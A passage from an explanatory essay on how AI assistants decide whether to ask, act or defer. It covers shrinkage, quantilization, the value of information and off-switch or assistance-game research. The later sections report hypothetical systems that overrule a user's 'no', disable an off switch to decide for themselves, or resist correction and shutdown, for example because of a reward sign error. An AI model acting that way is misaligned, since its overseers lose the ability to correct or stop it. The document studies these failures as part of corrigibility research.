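Shrinking equally reliable estimates doesn't change their order, but it can still stop the assistant from acting when even the best option is worse than doing nothing. The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, a familiar time might have an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5, and an unusual time an estimate of 5 with an error of 3. If the group average is 0 and $s$ is 1, the corrected values are 2.4 and 0.5, so the familiar time ranks higher.

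This also answers a possible objection to averaging. If a system started with the right probabilities and updated them correctly, it would already have shrunk its estimates, and the results of its chosen action would on average be no worse than it predicted. The optimizer's curse affects systems that use raw estimates without adjusting them, or that start with the wrong probabilities.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested shrinkage on language models that rewrote their own instructions. At each step, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions not used in the process. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis of single steps with 16 questions,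 the winning versions' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points of the true advantage.

Better estimates did not produce better final results, however. A rule that kept a new version only if its shrunken estimate showed an improvement did no better over whole runs than keeping the highest scorer. These tasks involved sorting questions and solving maths problems, not predicting people, but the selection works the same way. Shrinkage also depends on knowing $s$ and $e$. A developer can estimate both for actions that people have already responded to, but for an action nobody has tried, the developer has to guess the size of the likely error and which group the action belongs to.

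### Sampling from ordinary actions

An assistant can also stop looking for the very best action. Khalaf and colleagues suggest generating fewer answers, or choosing among them at random with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. They calculate these probabilities with the same Boltzmann model, applied to the assistant's choices instead of a person's. Finding the right amount of randomness requires some true ratings as well as predicted ones.

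Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a guarantee without requiring any true ratings. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the procedure. The designer starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The system ranks these actions by predicted utility and picks at random from the top share $q$. With $q$ at 10%, it picks from the tenth of ordinary actions that it predicts to be best, so its choice should be better than typical behaviour but not bizarre.

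The guarantee follows from how little the procedure changes the odds. Picking from the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If $\gamma(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ is its probability under quantilization, and $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

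Suppose one in a thousand of the ordinary ways to handle a diary clash would lose the client. A system that maximises predicted approval might choose such an action every time if its model of people overrated it. A system that picks at random from the top tenth would choose one at most 1% of the time, however wrong the model is, because the model affects only the ranking. Quantilization also reduces the optimizer's curse. Picking at random from the higher-rated half of the ten equally good meeting times would lower the average overestimate from 1.54 points to about 0.74.

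The guarantee only limits harm relative to ordinary actions, so it offers little protection if those actions are often harmful. *When to use quantilization* bases it on the assumption that people who specify a goal may forget some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. A smaller $q$ offers better predicted results but raises the limit on expected harm, which reaches 100 times the base level when $q$ is 1%.

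According to MIRI, quantilization also behaves poorly in repeated games. If a harm requires three particular steps in a row and the system picks from the top tenth of actions at each step, the sequence can become a thousand times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the designer would then need a base distribution over whole plans.

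That distribution is hard to choose when the costs depend on other people's reactions. In the merging example, people pull out only when they see a sign that the other driver will yield, which is about half the time. A robot that merged as often as they do but could not see the sign would meet an unyielding driver in about half of its attempts. The guarantee would limit costs to ten times those of this robot, rather than those of the people it copied.

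## When to ask or test before acting

The rules so far choose an action from what the system already knows. The diary assistant can also ask its user whether to move the client meeting, at a cost of 1 point for the interruption. Whether it should ask depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the assistant learns something before deciding. For a question with possible answers $y$, this is

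$$\text{VoI} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a EU(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_a EU(a).$$

The sum is the average result of hearing the answer and then taking the best action. The last term is the result of the best action without an answer. The assistant should ask if the difference outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose the assistant trusts model A's estimate of a 99% chance that the user will welcome the rescheduling, and the user always answers truthfully. If the assistant rescheduled without asking, it would gain an average of 9.4 points. If it asked, it would reschedule after a yes and do nothing after a no, for an average of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points before subtracting the 1 point lost by asking. The answer adds only 0.5 points, which is less than that 1 point, so the assistant should go ahead without asking.

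Model B puts the chance at 60%. Restoring its 20% weight lowers the forecast to 91.2% and the value of rescheduling to 4.72 points. Getting an answer first raises that value to 9.12 points, so the question is worth 4.4 points and the assistant should ask it.

| Chance of a welcome | Best action without asking | Result without asking | Result with a free answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
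| 99% | Reschedule | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 91.2% | Reschedule | 4.72 | 9.12 | 4.4 |
| 60% | Send a proposal | 1.6 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 5% | Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The assistant should ask whenever the chance is between 10% and 98%. Even a doubt too small to change its choice between the other actions can therefore justify a question. The assistant should ask once it gives model B a weight of about 2.6%, but it would prefer a proposal to rescheduling only once that weight reaches about 26%.

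Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. If the user could undo an unwelcome change at a loss of 3 points instead of 50, the answer would be worth only 0.088 × 3 = 0.26 points, and the assistant should reschedule without asking. The formula also applies to information gained by watching. Since a car can't question a bus driver, it can wait a few seconds to see whether the bus slows down.

### One question or a test of the model

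A truthful answer from one user is enough to decide what to do about one meeting, but it provides little evidence about which model is right, because both predict that most users will say yes. Testing means asking many people the same question in order to choose a model for future decisions.

Suppose the developer expects 1,000 decisions like this one. While the doubt remains, the assistant asks every time, and each decision is worth 9.12 − 1 = 8.12 points. If the developer learned that model A was right, the assistant could stop asking and gain 9.4 points each time. If model B was right, it would keep asking, and each decision would be worth 6 − 1 = 5 points. Weighted by the chances of the two models, the average is

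$$0.8 \times 9.4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 8.52.$$

Knowing which model is right therefore adds 0.4 points per decision, or 400 in total, even though the assistant can always ask. A test on 50 people subtracts 1 point per person, or 50 in total. It would almost certainly show which model is right, because model A predicts about 50 welcomes and model B about 30. The gain from knowing makes up for those 50 points after 125 decisions.

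All of that gain comes from asking fewer questions. A test is worth much more to a system that can't ask. If the assistant could only reschedule, send a proposal or do nothing, knowing which model was right would add 3.12 points per decision, because the assistant would switch to proposals if model B was right.

A developer could also pool the answers to questions that the assistant asks anyway. Five yeses in a row would raise the odds in favour of model A from 4:1 to about 49:1, enough for the assistant to stop asking. But even if model B were right, the assistant would get five yeses in a row about 8% of the time, so stopping that early is risky. Pooled answers also don't show whether users who agree to a change when asked would resent a program that made it without asking.

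### Language models that estimate the value of a question

In the diary example, the probabilities and payoffs are given. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model estimate the probabilities itself. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, then evaluates several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible want would answer, updates its probabilities for each answer, and works out the best action. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question is worth more than its penalty.

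The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, recommending a flight based on a user's past choices, and shopping from a request with details removed. They compared it with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, used their own judgement about when to ask, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The new method matched or beat the best of these agents in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the agents' thresholds and numbers of questions. They reported no tests with live users.

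One of their examples shows why confidence is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points, a correct animal earned 1, and each question subtracted 0.05 points. In the animal game, the new method stopped after question 8, when the model was 55% confident and had the right animal. A rule that required 90% confidence would have continued to question 17. In the medical case, the same rule would have stopped after question 9 with the wrong diagnosis. The new method continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis.

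The method failed when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one set of guessing games, Gemini scored −0.96 when each question deducted 0.2 points, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Gemini asked questions that were not worth the penalty, so it must have overestimated how much the answers would help. Poor probability estimates may have contributed, since the models' estimates were less accurate for medical conditions than for animals.

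A user can also correct an assistant after it acts. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) accounted for this with REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps getting a correction. They tested it on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several remakes, with another language model playing the user.

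With one small model and a fixed allowance of words, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions on average when users could not correct its answer. When they could, it asked 2.4 and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. In contrast, for a version that aimed to reduce uncertainty whether or not this would improve the answer, the total number of questions and corrections rose from 8.2 to 9.3 when users could make corrections.

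In a second test, REVOIR planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. Part of that advantage came from examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. Without them, it only matched the assistant that always asked, but with one-eleventh as many questions.

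More reasoning did not make ordinary assistants better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that they generally asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. Some instead covered several possible meanings in one answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when allowed to reason before answering, often listed the actors from every version of the film, and its direct answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions. Like the diary assistant's provisional proposal, such an answer works reasonably well whatever the user meant. But the scoring did not account for the extra reading, and this approach doesn't work when the assistant must choose a single action, such as moving a meeting to a new time.

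### Questions that real people answered

An assistant also has to choose good questions, and the best evidence comes from a study with real users. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to ask about details missing from a request for an image. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. When this user answered every question, training raised the share of missing details recovered from 28% to 78%. When the model wasn't allowed to ask anything, training made little difference, so it had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

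The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people over 456 rounds. Participants saw a picture and wrote a request for an image that matched it as closely as possible. They could answer up to 15 questions and stop whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
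| Gain in similarity to the picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity measure compares numerical summaries of the two images and has a maximum of 1, so both gains are small. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but the questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers. Counting questions alone would exaggerate how much effort the trained model saved. Pranav M R and colleagues also note that none of these figures measures mental effort.

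The study shows that training can improve what an assistant asks, but not when it asks. The assistant asked a question on every turn, and the participants decided when to stop. When the trained models decided when to stop in simulation, they stopped too early, and the share of missing details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Training with impatient simulated users did not make a model better at dealing with such users.

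The most obvious objection to asking is that it burdens the user, and these systems mostly assume how large that burden is. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, while REVOIR applies none until a message exceeds its word allowance. In the diary example, the assistant should ask as long as the burden of an interruption is below 4.4 points, so its exact size hardly matters for an occasional question. It matters more if the assistant asks 30 times a day and the user grows tired of it.

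### Waiting for an answer

Asking also takes time. Suppose a free slot for the client meeting may disappear before the user replies, which would make the answer useless. If there is a 91.2% chance that the user would welcome the change, asking is still better than rescheduling immediately as long as the chance of losing the slot is below about 37%.

A system can waste less time by doing something useful while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that rely on the same busy person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it in old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

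They show that having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner. In one of their examples, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the missing detail, and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if it finds nothing. An agent with another task should ask at once, because it can work on that task while the person answers. This raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still the best plan overall. Letting agents withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves can also improve the overall result while increasing the number of answers the person gives. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time.

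Agents that question the same person also delay one another. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on each task alone can always identify which question the person should answer next. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average loss was 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, including one that always asked.

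In another experiment, language-model agents chose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time, but they could ask a scripted person for it. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and search costs were low, the method cost 27% less on average than always asking. The experiment used only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely. In the model, agents also can't act on a guess and every answer is correct, so it leaves out the diary assistant's main choice.

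In July 2026, Thariq, a developer of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explained on the forum Hacker News that the company had changed the agent's tool for asking questions because users complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. One user described returning to a project that should have run for hours and finding that it had stopped early on to ask something. Other users objected to the change, and Anthropic made it optional. Thariq had not designed the tool as a safety check, but acknowledged that some people had come to rely on it as one. If an agent stops asking questions, its users may therefore lose a safeguard that its developer didn't know they relied on.

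### How often agents ask

Tests of coding agents have found very different rates of asking for clarification. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a test in which most models started writing code before they had clarified an ambiguous request. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, averaged 0.29 rounds of clarification per task. In an experiment by Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster, summarised separately by Vaughan (2026), the same model asked questions on 69% of tasks, about three each time. Edwards and Schuster had placed it in a system that separates looking for missing information from writing code. The tasks were different too, but the contrast suggests that an agent's tendency to ask depends heavily on the software around the model.

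Asking more questions did not help much in that experiment. Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of tasks, with almost nine per task, and solved 69% of the tasks on which it asked. Claude solved 66% of the tasks on which it asked, with about a third as many questions. Claude also solved 77% of the tasks on which it chose not to ask, which suggests that it often recognised when it had enough information.

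The best evidence from everyday use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a separate sample of its stops, it offered a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, tried to clarify a vague request in 13% and sought approval in 11%. Claude itself classified the sessions, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have been stopping at the right moments. Asking more often on harder tasks is sensible, but the value of a question also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would cause.

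### Answers that mislead

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate a classic result that seems to make asking safe. If asking has no drawbacks of its own and doesn't change the available actions, an agent that expects to choose the best action after each answer never expects to do worse by asking. The proof relies on the agent's current belief being the average of the beliefs it expects to have after the answer. In the diary example, a yes would raise the chance of a welcome to 100% and a no would lower it to zero, so the average is 0.912 × 100% + 0.088 × 0% = 91.2%, which is the assistant's current estimate. The assistant could always ignore the answer and do as well as before, so it would change its action only if it expected to do better.

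That average uses the agent's own predictions of how people will answer. If those predictions are wrong, asking can make the real result worse. Suppose 60% of users would welcome a change, but all users say yes when asked because they are busy or polite. An assistant that trusted model B and didn't ask would send a proposal and gain 1.6 points on average. If it asked and believed every yes, it would reschedule every time and lose 14 points on average, plus the points deducted for asking.

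Even a smaller share of careless answers can do harm. If the assistant believes every yes, asking becomes worse than sending a proposal when more than 17% of the users who would object say yes anyway. If it knew that half of them did so, it would put the chance that a user who said yes would welcome the action at only 75%, and would send a proposal. Asking would then add 0.4 points, less than the penalty for asking, so the assistant wouldn't ask.

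Careless answers matter less when the assistant would otherwise act without asking. With a 91.2% chance that the user would welcome the change, the assistant would reschedule if it didn't ask, so even a question that catches only some objections is useful. Asking would still be worthwhile if 77% of the users who objected said yes by mistake.

REVOIR remained among the most accurate methods when simulated users were inattentive, although its own model of users did not include inattentive replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated users brush off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", and up to 90% in further tests with one model. But an assistant can recognize that these replies contain no information, unlike a careless yes, which looks exactly like a considered one.

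### Valuing a check with the model in doubt

A more basic problem is that the system uses its model of people to decide whether checking that model is worthwhile. An assistant that is certain of model A values a question at 0.5 points. If model B is right, rescheduling without asking loses 14 points on average, while asking first and getting a truthful answer gains 6. The question is then worth 20 points, 40 times the assistant's estimate. The same assistant would put no value on a test of the model, because it believes it already knows the result.

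Giving model B some weight corrects the estimate, but the assistant needs a basis for that weight. It could check the weight, but to decide whether the check is worthwhile, it would need to estimate how reliable the weight is. That estimate could also be wrong, and deciding whether to check it would raise the same problem again.

Part of this regress is harmless, because doubts about doubts can always be averaged into a single probability. If the assistant thinks the weight on model B could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, with an average of 20%, its forecast is still 91.2% and it still asks. But the assistant can't tell from the averaging whether the resulting probability is reliable, so it needs a justification from outside the model.

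A track record could help estimate how much weight to give a model like B. Suppose a developer was equally confident about 40 earlier features, and users reacted much worse than predicted to three of them. That suggests a weight of about 7.5%, well above the 2.6% needed to justify asking. This estimate doesn't use model A's own confidence, but somebody still has to judge which past cases are similar enough to count. A record of predictions about familiar questions would be misleading for a new one, as it was for synthetic polls.

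Moderate errors in a system's estimates needn't be disastrous. Wang and colleagues gave their method wrong figures for how often the person was available and how likely a search was to succeed. Its cost rose from an average of 0.10% above the lowest possible to at most 0.74%, although it reached 10% in the worst case. However, the method still had the right description of the problem, and only the values were wrong. An assistant that has never considered model B has a worse kind of error, because its description of the problem leaves out a possibility.

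A developer can also replace the calculation with a fixed rule, such as always asking before an action that the system can't undo. Compared with never asking, always asking before moving a client meeting loses 0.5 points per decision if model A is right but saves 19 if model B is right.

Such a rule is practical only if it applies to few actions. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve everything an agent does, because this creates friction without necessarily making the agent safer. Anthropic develops agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data offer some support. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. In a separate sample of about a million actions by various agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so asking before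 each of those would mean about eight questions per thousand actions. Somebody still has to decide which actions require asking. This can involve a prediction about people, since an email is easy to correct only if the recipient is forgiving, but that prediction is much less demanding than a forecast of 99%.

A third approach is to calculate how much doubt would be enough to justify a check, instead of estimating how much doubt there is. For a single question about the client meeting, the break-even weight on model B is about 2.6%. For a 50-person test before 1,000 decisions, it is much lower. An assistant that would otherwise reschedule without asking gains 19 points per decision from discovering that model B is right, so the test pays if the weight $w$ on model B satisfies

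$$1{,}000 \times 19w > 50, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > 0.26\%.$$

The developer then only has to judge whether the model has more or less than about a 1 in 380 chance of being this badly wrong, which is often easier than estimating that chance exactly.

The threshold still depends on the alternative to model A, but only weakly if that alternative is bad. If only 20% of users would welcome the change, instead of 60%, the break-even weight for a single question falls from 2.6% to 1.3%. The regress remains a practical problem only when the developer's doubt is close to the threshold, or when nobody has imagined how badly people might react. A developer who gives model B a 1% chance of being right should let the assistant move a single meeting without asking, but should run the test before letting it move a thousand.

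## Whether uncertainty makes a system defer

An assistant defers when it leaves the decision to the user or accepts the user's correction. Asking a question isn't enough, because the assistant can still ignore the answer. Some researchers argue that designers needn't force a system to defer. In their view, a system that aims at what people want but is unsure what that is should expect better results from letting them decide.

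### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this argument as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, but only the person knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

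A perfectly rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore produces whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. That is never worse than acting, which produces $U$, or switching off, which produces 0. Since this is true for every possible value of $U$, it is also true on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

For the diary assistant, $U$ is either 10 or −50. With a 91.2% chance of a welcome, waiting is worth 4.4 points more than acting, the same as the value of the question in the previous section. If the assistant were certain of a welcome, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

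The argument holds only if the person's choice depends on $U$. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would give sometimes $U$ and sometimes 0, which on average can't exceed the larger of the two.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not they would welcome the change. Let $G$ be the average gain from welcome changes (0.912 × 10 = 9.12) and $L$ the average loss from unwelcome ones (0.088 × 50 = 4.4). Acting is worth $G - L$, and waiting is worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$. If acting is better than doing nothing, waiting is better still only when

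$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

| Assistant's forecast of a welcome | Highest error rate at which it should defer |
|---|---|
| 91.2% | 32.5% |
| 95% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% |

The more confident the assistant is, the fewer mistakes it takes to make it stop deferring. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) makes the same point with an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and deferring is worth 40.5, so a 1.2% chance of a misleading answer is enough to make booking at once the better choice.

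Such an assistant still has a reason to listen. But deferring is different from learning, as Neth points out, because an assistant that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. Suppose the diary assistant predicts a 99% chance that its user will welcome moving the meeting, and believes that the user answers wrongly 10% of the time. After a "no", it still puts that chance at 91.7%, so it would move the meeting and expect to gain 5 points.

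Sometimes that is the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also analysed people who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

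$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[s] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

where $s$ measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value. The last term is what corrections would lose if they came at random. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow their interests. In the toddler's case, both are small. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

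Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty made it defer more but propose worse actions, especially when it had many to choose from.

### Costly questions, further rounds and other information

The game also assumes that waiting has no downside. When it has one, a confident system should sometimes act without asking, as in the previous section. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) compare a system that always asks to a household robot that asks for permission before picking up each mug. They note that a robot that sometimes acts without asking may still stop when told to.

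Freedman and Gleave also let the game continue for many rounds. Suppose action $a$ is worth −1, action $b$ is worth 1, and 99 rounds remain after the robot proposes $a$ and the person tells it to switch off. The robot learns that $a$ is bad, but it may do better by staying on and proposing $b$. A third reply, "wait", solves this problem, because a rational person would then say "off" only if nothing else was worth doing. However, longer plans are harder to judge, so people will make more mistakes about them and the robot will have more reason to overrule people. Freedman and Gleave were somewhat reassured that when their robots failed, they typically paused or became cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan that the person had just rejected.

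A more serious problem arises if the system can learn what the person wants without giving them a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot might then disable its off switch, gather the information, and decide for itself. If the diary assistant's user answers wrongly 10% of the time, deferring is worth about 7.8 points. Deciding for itself would be worth 9.12 if the assistant could learn without error from the user's messages whether they would welcome the change.

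Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

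| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2. This plan averages 1 overall. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and waits only when it has the newer code.

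An assistant that could tell the user everything it knew could safely leave every decision to them. But Garber and colleagues prove that only partly closing this gap in knowledge, by giving the user more information or the assistant less, sometimes makes the best plan less deferential. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines this kind of private knowledge with uncertainty about what the user wants; earlier models treated the two separately.

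### Obedience with a wrong model

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders, each of which it can obey or disobey. If its model of the person is right, acting on its best estimate of their preferences is on average at least as good as blind obedience, and better if the person ever makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

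The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a user chooses meeting times partly to avoid rush hour, but the assistant considers only the length of each meeting and how close it is to lunch. Many of the user's orders will look like mistakes to the assistant. It will average them out, become confident about the user's preferences on those two factors, and start overruling sensible orders.

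Milli and colleagues simulated robots with ten possible actions in each round. Robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots obey more than they needed to, but they still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

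A wrong estimate of how rational people are can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the assistant overruled a "no" because it believed that the user answered wrongly 10% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, a "no" lowers the chance that the user would welcome the change from 99% to 50%, and moving the meeting loses 20 points on average instead of gaining 5. Milli and colleagues found that a robot could avoid this kind of error by inferring what people want from their orders alone, with no prior beliefs. If such a robot wrongly assumes that a person is twice as noisy as they are, it doubles its estimate of how much they care about each feature, which leaves its ranking of the actions unchanged.

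The same robot can also test its own model. If it has the right list of features, it should almost always be able to find preferences that make any single order the best choice. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders while it checked whether it could find such preferences for each one. If it failed too often, it obeyed all later orders. This improved its results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

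### A sign error

The test works only if the rest of the system is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in the reward function itself. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games, in which a system tries to help a person whose goal it doesn't know.)

In Carey's example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants, which the system is supposed to learn from the person's orders. But there is a 10% chance that its reward function has a plus sign where it should have a minus, so that it values the risky action at 2 or 54. A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 points on average,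 which is more than the 2 points that the best outcome is worth.

Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty system values being off at 0 and finishing the risky action at no less than 2. The system is still uncertain about what the person wants, but none of the possibilities it considers gives it a reason to stop. The theorems about deference don't apply, since they assume the system draws the right conclusions from what it observes.

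If the designer instead hard-codes the system to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9 points. Even hard-coding fails if the system can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey tried two ways of removing the incentive to do so. A large reward for shutting down made even the correct system shut down. A reward equal to what the system expected from continuing worked if avoiding the switch had some drawback for the system, but failed if avoiding it had even a trivial benefit.

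Carey also found a fault that the ten-order test would miss. Suppose a system mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. When the person orders the good one, the system's prediction looks perfect, but once the test is over, the system performs the bad one every time.

### How broad the hypotheses must be

One reply is that Carey's system was not uncertain enough. Suppose it had allowed a 10% chance that its sign was wrong, and estimated that only 1% of situations that don't call for a shutdown would produce a shutdown order by mistake. After a shutdown order, it would put the chance of disaster at about 84% and expect to lose 38 points by continuing, so it would switch off. But if it had given the sign error less than about a 1.1% chance, it would treat the order as a mistake.

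Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, defends the framework in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Yudkowsky's side argues that a system will eventually learn all it can from people, after which it gains nothing by letting them correct it. If it has settled on the wrong goal by then, it will resist correction. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself earlier. Russell replies that a system can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers ruled out every better one at the start. With a weak enough prior, it would keep asking permission and acting cautiously. Russell thinks people would probably do far better with the system than on their own even if its prior left out their true goal, as long as it included one whose pursuit gave them 99.9% of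 the benefit.

That last condition is demanding because it concerns the results of pursuing the goal, not how closely the goal resembles the true one. Two goals can match on nearly everything people have ever done and still lead a powerful optimiser to very different actions. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values in this sense. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement comes down to whether a system could reach a wrong model that nobody can correct.

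The number of hypotheses is a poor guide to whether they are broad enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that handles more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. That list would still be too narrow if a player cared about something that isn't a goal in the game.

A broad list of goals also doesn't help if the system misunderstands how people express them. Gleave gives the example of an assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the assistant may conclude that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes. To be corrected, it has to doubt its model of how people answer as well as its model of what they like. Carey adds that reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so real systems will need shortcuts, any of which could introduce an error that the system doesn't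 consider.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection to assistance games, which assume that a person has a utility function and that the system only has to learn it. If some values can't be measured on a common scale, no such function exists, and the system can't find the right one by considering more candidates.

### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) addresses part of that objection. Raters who compare answers for a reward model have to pick one even when they can't say that either is better, and they may choose the other one if asked again later. A system that assumes people have a complete ranking will treat this as irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want systems to represent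 the possibility that two options are incomparable.

The model assumes that the person is rational within limits and reveals preferences through choices. A system that makes only a single best guess about what such a person wants can't be relied on to defer, so it must also represent its uncertainty. An earlier paper on the same model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), assumed that the person and the robot both know the robot's starting beliefs, but acknowledged that this is unlikely in practice.

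Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found that a robot can be impossible to correct even when the true goal is on its list. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.) A person and a robot each have one block left to place. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives that goal a probability $b$ of only 20%. It assumes that people place blocks as if they were working alone, so when the person puts a block at the side, which suits either shape, its belief rises only to

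$$\frac{2b}{1+b} = \frac{0.4}{1.2} \approx 33\%.$$

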